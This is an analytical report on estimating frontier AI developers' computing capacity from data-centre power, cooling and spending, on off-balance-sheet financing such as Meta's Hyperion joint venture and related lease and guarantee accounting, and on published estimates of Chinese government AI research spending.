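Data centres are much harder to hide than purchase orders. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application often lists the number of generators and their power. Satellite images show the substation and the cooling equipment, which usually sits on the roof or beside the building.

Cooling is useful because nearly all the electricity that computers draw turns into heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number and size of the fans predict how much heat a unit can remove. The estimate then takes one line:

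IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment, including servers and networking but not cooling. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and used its model to estimate their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water capacity, listed in a permit for the site, converts to almost exactly the same figure.

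The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to units that turned out to be air-cooled condensers, and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch now estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has more evidence for some sites than for others. For OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, six sources give between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch chose 147.

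Once Epoch has a figure for the power, it divides that by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips. If it doesn't know the type of chip, it infers the type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

The data centres in the database held an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so even the database's coverage is very uncertain. Many sites below 100 megawatts are probably missing, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though one of them can hold tens of thousands of chips. Images also don't show who rents the machines, and Epoch says that the arrangement at any given site is often secret, so data-centre evidence is much better for identifying owners than users.

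### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

Of the five developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.9 gigawatts correspond to a median of 1.743 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each.

A real H100 needs more power than that. In a standard server, it accounts for 1,275 watts, including its share of the power used by the server's processors, memory and fans. Multiplying by the earlier factor of 1.14 for networking brings the total to 1,453 watts. Newer chips draw more power but also do more computation.

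| Chip | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,453 watts | 1.00 | 1,453 watts |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | about 830 watts |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 870 watts | 0.66 | about 1,330 watts |

OpenAI's average falls between those of the two Nvidia chips because it was using both generations. OpenAI hasn't published the mix, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year were in the same proportions as Nvidia's sales that year, after a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. Suppose Nvidia sold a million chips needing 1,500 watts each and a million needing 1,000 watts each. The 1,500-watt chips account for 60% of the power, so if OpenAI added 100 megawatts, Epoch would assign 60 megawatts to them and 40 to the 1,000-watt chips, or 40,000 chips of each kind. Epoch keeps older chips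 in the total because OpenAI reportedly rents on multiyear contracts.

The power needed per H100-equivalent falls as newer chips arrive, from about 1.9 kilowatts at the end of 2023 to 1.6 at the end of 2024. The capacity that OpenAI added during 2025 needed slightly less than 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Applying the 2025 average to every data centre would overestimate the computing power of one built in 2023 and underestimate that of one full of the latest chips.

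Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. Some of the uncertainty comes from minor sources, such as rounding in the published figures. A more serious problem is that OpenAI didn't say whether its gigawatt figures referred to IT power or total facility power, which includes cooling. Epoch puts a 90% probability on IT power. If the figures referred to total facility power, OpenAI would have just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

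Epoch also estimates OpenAI's chip count from its spending. OpenAI reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch uses these annual totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divides by the going price of a chip-hour. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the power-based figure but with a wider interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

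The close match in 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI assumed that the power figures referred to IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power and partly because this assumption agreed better with an estimate from spending. The spending data therefore can't fully confirm the result.

### The other four developers

These are Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference together.

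| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
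| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about its two main sites |

To produce an interval, Epoch gives every uncertain input a range of plausible values, runs the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and discards the lowest and highest 5% of results. The intervals are therefore only as reliable as the ranges Epoch's researchers chose.

The main source for Anthropic's power capacity is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of this powered Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. The exact share matters little, since raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the median estimate by only 15%.

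Reported spending and estimated power are harder to reconcile for Anthropic than for OpenAI. By the memo's estimate, Anthropic has about three quarters of OpenAI's power, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. The audited compute bill in Anthropic's prospectus, $7.33 billion, narrows the gap only slightly. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it rents many Trainium chips and TPUs, which are cheaper. Amazon's Indiana campus, reportedly built for Anthropic, makes the power estimate more believable. It held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic was renting many other chips elsewhere.

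**Google DeepMind.** The range is so wide because nobody outside Google knows how much of its fleet DeepMind uses. Epoch estimates that Google owned chips equal to 4.98 million H100s and that 69% of this capacity was running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Cloud rents machines to outside customers but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses, so some of its compute counts as DeepMind's. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half:

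0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applying that share to 3.42 million gives roughly 1.58 million. Epoch's range for DeepMind's share is 32% to 67%, so the high end of this guess gives about twice the result of the low end.

The available evidence doesn't narrow down DeepMind's compute much. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's compute. If Cloud takes half, only 10% is left for search, advertising and consumer use of Gemini, which seems far too little. Alphabet also reports $16.76 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" for 2025, mostly shared AI research. That figure includes staff and some legal costs and philanthropy, but Google pays much less for its own TPUs than OpenAI pays for rented Nvidia chips. Epoch takes the figure as mild evidence that DeepMind had about as much research compute as OpenAI.

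**Meta Superintelligence Labs.** Meta owned about 2.31 million H100-equivalents, and roughly three quarters of them were running. The rest of the estimate depends on how Meta divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Those systems are now large transformers, the type of neural network that chatbots use, and Meta credits them with much of its growth in 2025.

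Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, but the lab could still have received more than half of the AI spending. Suppose AI took 70% of capital expenditure and the core business took 51%. The core business could have used all of the 30% that wasn't for AI and only 21% that was, which would leave the lab with 49%, or 70% of the AI spending. Epoch uses a range of 33% to 80% for the lab's share and calls it "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'", which seems about right. It also adds a small amount for machines that Meta had started to rent.

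**SpaceXAI.** This estimate is less uncertain because SpaceX and its executives have said how many chips its Colossus sites contain. Those sites had 554,000 H100-equivalents running by the end of 2025, and Epoch adds about 61,000 for rented machines and smaller sites, for a total of about 615,000. The model in Epoch's documentation gives a slightly higher total of 635,000, after allowing for a one-in-three chance that some of the next group of chips was already running.

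Estimates of this kind also go out of date quickly because companies rent chips to one another. By the middle of 2026, the Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but SpaceXAI had only around 1.1 million available because Anthropic was renting the rest. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips starting in October.

Epoch's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic may also cover different kinds of computing. Anthropic pays for the computing when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, so Epoch's figure for Anthropic includes those machines. The figure for OpenAI probably excludes the machines that Microsoft runs, which OpenAI didn't pay for. Epoch estimates that these choices about what to count may shift the developers' totals by 10% to 25%.

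### Less than half of the world's AI compute

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take one quarter to install, that is 38% of the 16 million that were operating worldwide. If they take two quarters, the world total drops to 12 million and the share rises to 51%. That share is too high, because a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from chips sold. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, though it describes these estimates as more tentative than its standard data.

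Epoch doesn't break down the rest but suggests that much of it goes to smaller language-model developers, companies running models that anyone can download, and systems for recommendations, images, biology and robotics. An analyst who treated all the world's AI chips as frontier development would overstate it more than twofold, even if the chips serving the five developers' customers counted as development.

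OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a much larger share of the world's computing power. Both grew faster than the industry in 2025, when OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled and the world's total tripled. In Epoch's illustration, two developers that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and keep growing at those rates would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

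### From FLOP to dollars

A chip count shows how fast a developer could compute. An analyst can estimate the cost of a particular training run with the formula introduced earlier, which put a 10^25 FLOP run at about $22 million, assuming 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The table varies both assumptions across the ranges that Denain and Wu use for ordinary training.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
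|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18.7 million | $28 million | $37 million | $56 million |
| 25% | 11.2 million | $17 million | $22 million | $34 million |
| 35% | 8.0 million | $12 million | $16 million | $24 million |

Two less obvious choices, the number format and the utilisation assumed for reinforcement learning, can matter as much. The table assumes a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, for 16-bit numbers. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10^15 for a model trained with 8-bit numbers, which lowers the cost to about $15 million at the middle values. Reinforcement learning raises the cost, because the model spends much of its time generating answers and the chips run well below their top speed. At 5% utilisation, the bottom of the range in Denain and Wu's main text, the same 10^25 FLOP would cost about $112 million. As developers do more reinforcement learning, the FLOP total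 becomes a worse guide to what a model cost.

The formula can also estimate how many FLOP a fleet could perform. If each of OpenAI's 1.743 million H100-equivalents performed like an H100 at 25% utilisation, the fleet would perform 10^25 FLOP in about six and a half hours and 1.4 × 10^28 in a year. The annual figure would be 0.8 × 10^28 at 15% utilisation and 1.9 × 10^28 at 35%.

Renting that fleet for a year would cost $30.5 billion at $2 per chip-hour, or $20.5 billion at $1.34, the middle of the range that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long contracts. Both sums are well above the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent in 2025, as expected, because OpenAI had far fewer chips for most of that year.

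Epoch uses the same relation in reverse to estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which suggests a rate of about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. Renting one H100-equivalent at $1.95 per hour for the 8,760 hours in a year costs about $17,100, so Anthropic was renting about 209,000 of them.

An analyst can estimate construction costs more directly from power, but needs to know whether the figure refers to IT power or total facility power. The $38 billion given earlier for a one-gigawatt data centre refers to IT power. Epoch AI attributes $26 billion of it to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. A gigawatt of total facility power typically costs $30 billion, because some of that power runs the cooling. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would therefore have cost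 about $72 billion to build if the figure refers to IT power, or $57 billion if it refers to total facility power.

### Idle chips and unknown purposes

All of these estimates describe capacity. When Epoch AI says that a developer "uses" a chip, it means that the chip is available to that developer, and it doesn't model how often chips are idle. Suppose two developers each rent 100,000 H100s at the same price, and one keeps them all busy while the other leaves a fifth idle between jobs. Their power capacity, rental bills and H100-equivalents would be identical, but the second would do 20% less computing if its busy chips ran at the same speed. Electricity meters might show the difference, but the published gigawatt figures can't because they give the maximum power the equipment can draw.

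Physical evidence shows even less about what chips are used for, since the same chips can train models or serve customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. That would put about 900,000 H100-equivalents on R&D, with final training runs probably using a minority of them. Epoch took the split from reported spending because it could not have been determined from power disclosures or satellite images.

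## Data centres and debts kept off company balance sheets

How a data centre appears in a company's accounts depends heavily on who paid for it. An AI developer that builds its own data centre records the cost as construction proceeds. If an outside fund builds the data centre and the developer agrees to rent it, the developer may record very little until the lease begins. Outsiders can count the chips in either case without knowing who paid for the building.

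*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes the usual arrangement. Investors set up a special purpose vehicle, which borrows privately to build the data centre. The technology company typically takes a minority stake, signs a long contract to use the site and may add guarantees. The vehicle repays its lenders out of the rent. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the company's obligations work much like debt but mostly stay off its balance sheet.

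### The Hyperion transaction

Meta secured about $60 billion for data centres in October 2025, half of which won't appear on its balance sheet as debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025). That half was for Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that a joint venture would own the campus. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. Each side pays its share of about $27 billion in development costs. Meta manages the construction and the property, and will rent the whole campus.

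Meta had already started building, and it contributed the land and the unfinished works to the venture. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

The borrower is a separate company called Beignet Investor, which issued $27.3 billion of bonds due in 2049. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) describes Beignet as jointly owned by Meta and Blue Owl, but Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated! Ernst & Young issues warning* (2026) describes it as a holding company for part of Blue Owl's stake. The second account fits better with S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*, which says Beignet borrowed to finance "its partnership with Meta".

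The $27.3 billion of debt and the $27 billion construction budget are close only by coincidence. Blue Owl's 80% share of the budget is $21.6 billion, which is $5.7 billion less than the debt. Part of that difference presumably covers interest until Meta starts paying rent.

The budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network connections, but not servers. S&P Global Ratings puts the campus at 2.064 gigawatts, so the budget comes to about $13 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's typical $12 billion. If the 2.064 gigawatts refers to IT power, servers and networking at Epoch's typical $26 billion per gigawatt would cost about $54 billion, twice the campus budget. According to *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), by the rating agency Moody's, tenants usually buy the machines themselves when they take over such a building.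 Most of the cost of computing at Hyperion will therefore probably appear in Meta's ordinary capital expenditure.

Meta's leases begin in 2029. Each has a first term of four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the SEC for the quarter to March 2026, puts the commitment for the first term at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. If Meta stayed for 20 years at the same rent, it would pay about $62 billion.

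A four-year lease is poor security for bonds that run until 2049, so Meta added a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. The guarantee sets a threshold value for each property, and the thresholds total about $28 billion at first and decline over time. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met, Meta pays any shortfall between the property's value and its threshold. For example, if Meta left the whole campus when the thresholds totalled $24 billion and the campus was worth $18 billion, it would owe $6 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee was crucial to attracting lenders.

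| Amount | What it is | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About $27 billion | Development budget | In the venture's accounts, as it builds |
| $27.3 billion | Bonds | In Beignet's accounts, as debt |
| $2.37 billion | Meta's stake in the venture, March 2026 | On Meta's balance sheet, as an investment |
| $12.31 billion | Meta's commitment for the first lease term | In Meta's footnotes |
| About $28 billion | The most Meta could owe under the guarantee | In Meta's footnotes |
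| $45.99 billion | The most Meta says it could lose | In Meta's footnotes |

The last figure adds Meta's stake, its lease commitments, the maximum guarantee payment and the money it still expects to put into the venture, which must be about $3.3 billion of the total. The total is the most Meta could lose, and it is a poor measure of what the campus costs.

### Three accounting tests

American accounting rules have separate tests for the venture, the lease and the guarantee.

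The venture is a "variable interest entity", a type of company in which actual control counts for more than ownership shares. *THE CLOCKS ON ONE BUILDING* (Perera, 2026) explains that Meta would have to consolidate the venture, which means including all its assets and debts in Meta's own accounts, if Meta both controlled the decisions that drive the venture's economic results and had a potentially significant exposure to those results. Meta is clearly exposed, but it does not consolidate the venture because it says it can't direct the decisions it identifies as most important, which are those about finding new tenants and selling properties.

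**Lease term.** When a lease begins, the tenant records a liability for the rent it has promised. Renewal years count only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70%. The main components in a data centre last four to six years, so a tenant that renews after four years may soon have to buy a new generation of hardware. Moody's accepts that companies can therefore justifiably conclude that renewal is not reasonably certain. On that judgement, Meta's liability in 2029 would cover only the first four years of rent. It is zero now because the leases haven't started.

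Companies generally have to record a guarantee at its fair value when they give it, even if they don't expect to pay. But when a residual value guarantee is part of a lease, the tenant records a liability only if a payment is "probable". The tenant pays only if the lease ends and the property is worth less than the threshold. Meta says payments are not probable, and it has recorded no liability.

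Moody's points out that a company can meet neither the second test nor the third. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Meta renews, which is too low for the renewal rent to count. The 40% chance that it leaves is also too low for a guarantee payment to be considered probable. Meta must either renew or leave, and each could cost billions of dollars, but neither cost appears as a liability.

### What the auditor and the critics say

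Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the decision not to consolidate the venture but flagged it as a "critical audit matter", a label for the hardest judgments in an audit. IFR reports that EY found the question "especially challenging". Auditors of large companies rarely apply this label to a single well-known transaction, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

The main objection is that Meta appears to control the venture. TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion* summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis which argued that Meta's central role in running the site, its responsibility for delays and cost overruns, and its guarantee all point towards consolidation. If building and running the campus affect the venture's results more than finding a replacement tenant does, Meta's conclusion is hard to defend. Meta's best reply is that the venture's investors will earn agreed rent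 for as long as Meta stays, so their main uncertainty is what happens if it leaves. In January 2026, four Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, cited the deal when they asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of American regulators, to investigate AI-related debt.

Moody's and S&P disagree about the guarantee. David Gonzales of Moody's told IFR that the accounting under current rules did not match the deal's expected economics, and Moody's may add an amount to its own measure of Meta's debt. S&P, which Beignet hired to analyse the deal, adds nothing for the guarantee because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold. S&P also thinks Meta is free enough to leave to justify keeping the venture off its books, though it says the site's importance to Meta would normally be a reason to consolidate.

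S&P's rating of the bonds nevertheless relies on the guarantee. According to Perera, S&P concluded that the guarantee would be enough to repay the remaining debt in most plausible cases in which Meta left. The two positions are consistent, since a guarantee can protect lenders even if nobody expects to use it. But S&P's treatment of Meta's debt depends on an appraisal of a campus built for Meta alone, and Meta would most likely leave if demand for AI computing collapsed.

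Meta's accounting may well be correct under the rules, and Moody's criticises the rules more than Meta's interpretation of them. The dispute matters less for measuring resources, because Meta will occupy the whole campus whichever company's accounts include it.

Meta repeated the structure in July 2026, when it announced a venture in El Paso, Texas, in which funds managed by BlackRock, another investment firm, will own 80%. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reports $12.5 billion of debt, four-year leases with four options to extend, and a guarantee of about $13 billion. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes an expansion of the Louisiana site to 5 gigawatts, so the $27 billion venture no longer covers everything Meta plans there.

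### Leases that have not begun and equipment not yet delivered

Most off-balance-sheet obligations are simpler than Hyperion. A company signs an ordinary lease on a building still under construction, and the lease stays off its balance sheet until the building is ready. Moody's found that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had promised $969 billion in future lease payments by the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that hadn't begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier.

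Meta's off-balance-sheet lease commitments grew from $182.88 billion in March 2026 to $278.99 billion in June, according to BTW Media, and in July Meta signed about $68 billion more. 9fin reports that Microsoft's rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year.

These totals depend heavily on the length of the contracts. Meta's July leases run for 18 to 20 years, so the $68 billion commitment is roughly $3.6 billion a year. Hyperion will cost about $3.1 billion a year in rent, but its commitment is only $12.31 billion because the first term is short. Comparing only the total commitments makes the July leases look more than five times as large, although the annual payments are similar.

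Purchase commitments cover things a company has agreed to buy but hasn't received. Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancellable commitments in March 2026, mostly for cloud capacity from other companies, servers, network equipment and data centres. About $90 billion was due by the end of 2027. The total also includes consumer devices made by Meta's Reality Labs division, so it isn't purely an AI figure. Meta also had a separate obligation to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity, which will shrink if the provider finds other customers.

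Equipment goes on a company's balance sheet when it arrives, even if the company hasn't paid for it. At the end of March, Meta owed $16.0 billion for property and equipment already in its accounts. Counting only cash payments would miss those assets, while counting purchase commitments would include many machines that nobody has built yet.

### Suppliers that guarantee their customers' debts

A new cloud company may have a tenant and a site but not be creditworthy enough to borrow money for chips. A chip maker can help by promising to pay the lender or landlord if the cloud company can't. The cloud company then gets its loan and buys chips from the chip maker, which pays nothing under the guarantee unless the cloud company defaults.

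Nvidia's use of such guarantees caused a dispute among its executives in 2026. Business Today, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says Nvidia was considering billions of dollars in guarantees for companies that could not afford its chips. Nico Caprez, the son-in-law of then chief executive Jensen Huang, was offering financing to new cloud companies and data-centre developers. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, asked how Nvidia should choose these companies, assess the guarantees and calculate the returns.

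Kress helped halve Nvidia's proposed commitment to one OpenAI data-centre project, and the parties signed the smaller agreement on 17 August. Huang then asked for a framework to judge whether a guarantee was worthwhile, taking into account the chip sales it could generate. Nvidia paused some other deals. In public, Kress defended the company's support for its customers and denied that it was circular financing. She has since also become interim chief executive.

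Halving the guarantee didn't necessarily halve the data centre, because OpenAI or another company might cover the rest. Guarantees measure how much risk a supplier has accepted. If Nvidia guarantees a $5 billion loan that a customer spends on chips, an analyst who added the guarantee to the purchase would count $10 billion for $5 billion worth of chips. But if many buyers could not borrow without Nvidia's support, chip sales are a weaker sign of what customers can afford.

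### Vehicles linked to xAI and Oracle

Other companies' vehicles are less well documented than Hyperion. xAI's owner, SpaceX, raised $32 billion of debt in November 2026 to fund access to chips. *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard, gives this as an example of an off-balance-sheet transaction. Hyperion's debt finances buildings instead. Chips lose their value much sooner than buildings, so the same amount of debt buys a larger but shorter-lived quantity of compute.

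Oracle's best-known arrangement involves Vantage, a data-centre developer. CNA's *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* (2025) cites a $38 billion loan linked to Oracle's Vantage sites. Oracle also has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing, which Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* gives as an example of a contract that helps cloud companies borrow. Oracle has less room for extra debt than the other large cloud companies, and its credit rating was only two notches above junk when IFR reported on the Moody's opinion.

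### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of off-balance-sheet AI obligations range from hundreds of billions of dollars to $4.5 trillion. The financial research firm 9fin has published one. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports another by Morgan Stanley, Protos reports estimates by the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, and Business Standard reports one by the Bank of England. The Bank for International Settlements describes the practice of keeping these obligations off balance sheets but gives no total.

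| Estimate by | Amount | Companies | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, end of 2025 | $662 billion | Five large cloud and internet companies | Leases that have not begun |
| Morgan Stanley, August 2026 | $1.1 trillion | The same five | Leases on data centres that have not begun |
| Morgan Stanley, August 2026 | $1.7 trillion | The five plus Nvidia and Broadcom | Purchase commitments |
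| 9fin, 2026 | $2.7 trillion | Large cloud companies, chip makers and SpaceX | Off-balance-sheet commitments |
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | More than $3 trillion | Seven | Over $1 trillion of leases not begun, and over $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that require payment regardless of use |
| ECB, November 2026 | $4.5 trillion | Eight, including Anthropic | Promised payments for data centres, cloud computing and chips |
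| Bank of England, November 2026 | More than $4 trillion | Large cloud companies | "Financial exposure", with no published breakdown in the news report |

Part of the range reflects growth during the year, and part reflects the choice of companies. Morgan Stanley's seven companies are the ECB's eight without Anthropic. If the Federal Reserve used the same seven, Anthropic's commitments (about $900 billion by November) could explain much of the gap between the two central banks' figures. But Anthropic owes much of that money to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, which are also on the ECB's list and have their own commitments for the same capacity.

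The ECB's figure is also uncertain because Europa Press' *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA* reports it only as more than $4 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, while Protos gives a more exact figure.

None of these totals measures spending on frontier AI. They include computing for advertising and ordinary cloud customers, and the Moody's figure includes leases on other kinds of property. They also add up payments due over many years. Moody's doesn't discount these payments, so a dollar due in 2045 counts as much as one due next month. The central banks publish such totals to show what companies would still owe if AI revenue fell short of expectations, and the figures are much better suited to that purpose than to measuring resources.

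### How to find these obligations

Companies disclose many of these obligations, but in different parts of their filings. Moody's advises investors to read both the footnote on leases and the one on future contractual commitments. Understanding Hyperion also requires the note on "non-marketable equity investments", where Meta describes the venture. Searching a filing for "variable interest entity", "maximum exposure to loss", "not yet commenced" and "residual value guarantee" finds most of these disclosures.

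Comparing successive filings also helps, because one may omit details given in another. In its report for September 2025, Meta stated that the guarantee would last for the first 16 years of operations. The passages that Moody's quotes from the next annual report omit this duration but add that payments were not probable, which explains why Meta had recorded no liability.

Bond documents and credit reports are the next sources to check. Beignet sold its bonds privately, but S&P's rating reports give the size of the campus and explain how the guarantee protects lenders. The auditor's report identifies difficult judgments but doesn't provide an alternative balance sheet.

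The company on the other side of a contract may disclose more than the developer does. The neocloud CoreWeave borrows against specific customers' contracts and files the loan agreements with the SEC. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, traced an $8.5 billion loan reportedly secured by Meta's contracts. CoreWeave redacted the customer's name, so the link to Meta comes from press reports. The filings show that customers' duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity. In this case the debt is on CoreWeave's balance sheet rather than Meta's, and an analyst can count the chips as an ordinary asset.

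### What to count as in use

A measure of compute now in use should include every operating data centre available to a developer, whether the developer owns it, rents it or holds a minority stake in it. It should leave out leases that haven't begun, undelivered equipment and guarantees. Under this rule, Meta's Hyperion leases add nothing to the measure in 2026.

When Meta moves in, the whole campus should count towards its total, because its 20% stake doesn't affect how much of the campus it uses. The annual cost could be either the rent or the building's cost spread over its life, but not both. Multiplying the campus's $27 billion cost by Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 for buildings gives about $3.5 billion a year, fairly close to the $3.1 billion in rent. The cost of Meta's own servers would then be added.

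A measure of annual investment needs a different rule, because builders are using labour and materials at Hyperion now. According to the accounts, Meta's stake in the venture rose by $0.54 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the whole increase was Meta's 20% share of development costs, the two sides together put in roughly $2.7 billion. Including the 80% that Blue Owl's funds paid would therefore add about $2.2 billion, or 11%, to the $19.0 billion that Meta spent on its own property and equipment that quarter.

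## Government money, inside and outside published budgets

Governments pay for AI through research grants, defence programmes, investment funds and state-owned companies, and support it with cheap credit, land and electricity. Grants usually appear in a published budget, but much of the rest appears elsewhere or isn't labelled as AI. Published totals for the same country and year can therefore differ more than tenfold. Most also cover far more than frontier development, including university research, factory robots and chip plants.

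### Two estimates of Chinese AI research in 2018

In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated China's total spending on AI systems at $12 billion for 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not specify government money or research, but commentators often treated her prediction as a figure for public research. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Acharya and Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology built their own estimate from Chinese documents.

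Acharya and Arnold started with the Chinese finance ministry's figure for public spending on science and technology in 2018, which was 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion). Of this, 436.7 billion yuan went to basic research, applied research and experimental development, the three activities that make up R&D. The ministry has no separate line for AI, so they picked large programmes with published project descriptions, measured how much of each concerned AI, and assumed that the rest of the budget had the same proportion.

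The estimate for basic research used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. A search of its 2018 grants for terms such as "machine learning" found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the total. The foundation's own statistics gave 1.2% for AI and 3.2% for AI and automation together.

For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 sub-projects. A strict definition, which required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks, matched 22 sub-projects. A loose definition that also accepted robotics and "smart" systems matched 85. Weighted by funding, these were 3% and 13% of the total. They lowered the upper figure to 10%, partly because much of the robotics money probably paid for hardware.

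Acharya and Arnold's estimate of military AI R&D was mostly guesswork. The ministry's total included 308.8 billion yuan that the ministry had not assigned to any line. They assumed that all of this could have been military, that about 60% of it was R&D, and that 1% to 10% of the R&D concerned AI.

| Type of research, 2018 | Total spending, billions of yuan | Assumed AI share | AI spending, billions of yuan |
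|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Military, at most | 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 ($2.0–8.4 billion) |

Acharya and Arnold attach "very low certainty" to their total for 2018 and conclude only that China's government probably spent a few billion dollars on AI, and at most close to $10 billion. The largest row in their estimate depends on a sample of funding calls worth 13.6 billion yuan, less than 4% of the spending it represents, and ministries issued most of those calls after 2018. The upper limit is more convincing than the range, because spending on AI would have had to take up almost a third of China's $63.3 billion in civil research spending to reach even $20 billion.

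In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined how much Chinese spending is fairly comparable to US federal spending. They worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. They counted Chinese spending as comparable only if it came from the central government, focused on both AI and research, and was likely to be spent. For the last condition, they classed each amount as actual, estimated, budgeted or aspirational.

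Colvin and colleagues tested four channels. The science foundation passed, with $32 million of AI research in 2018. The National Key R&D Programs ($24 million) and the Megaprojects ($82 million), which aim at breakthroughs in key technologies, passed in part. Guidance funds, which are state-sponsored investment funds, failed. The total of $138 million is a lower bound. The researchers decline to estimate national spending because nobody can examine the other 90% of China's civil research budget in the same detail.

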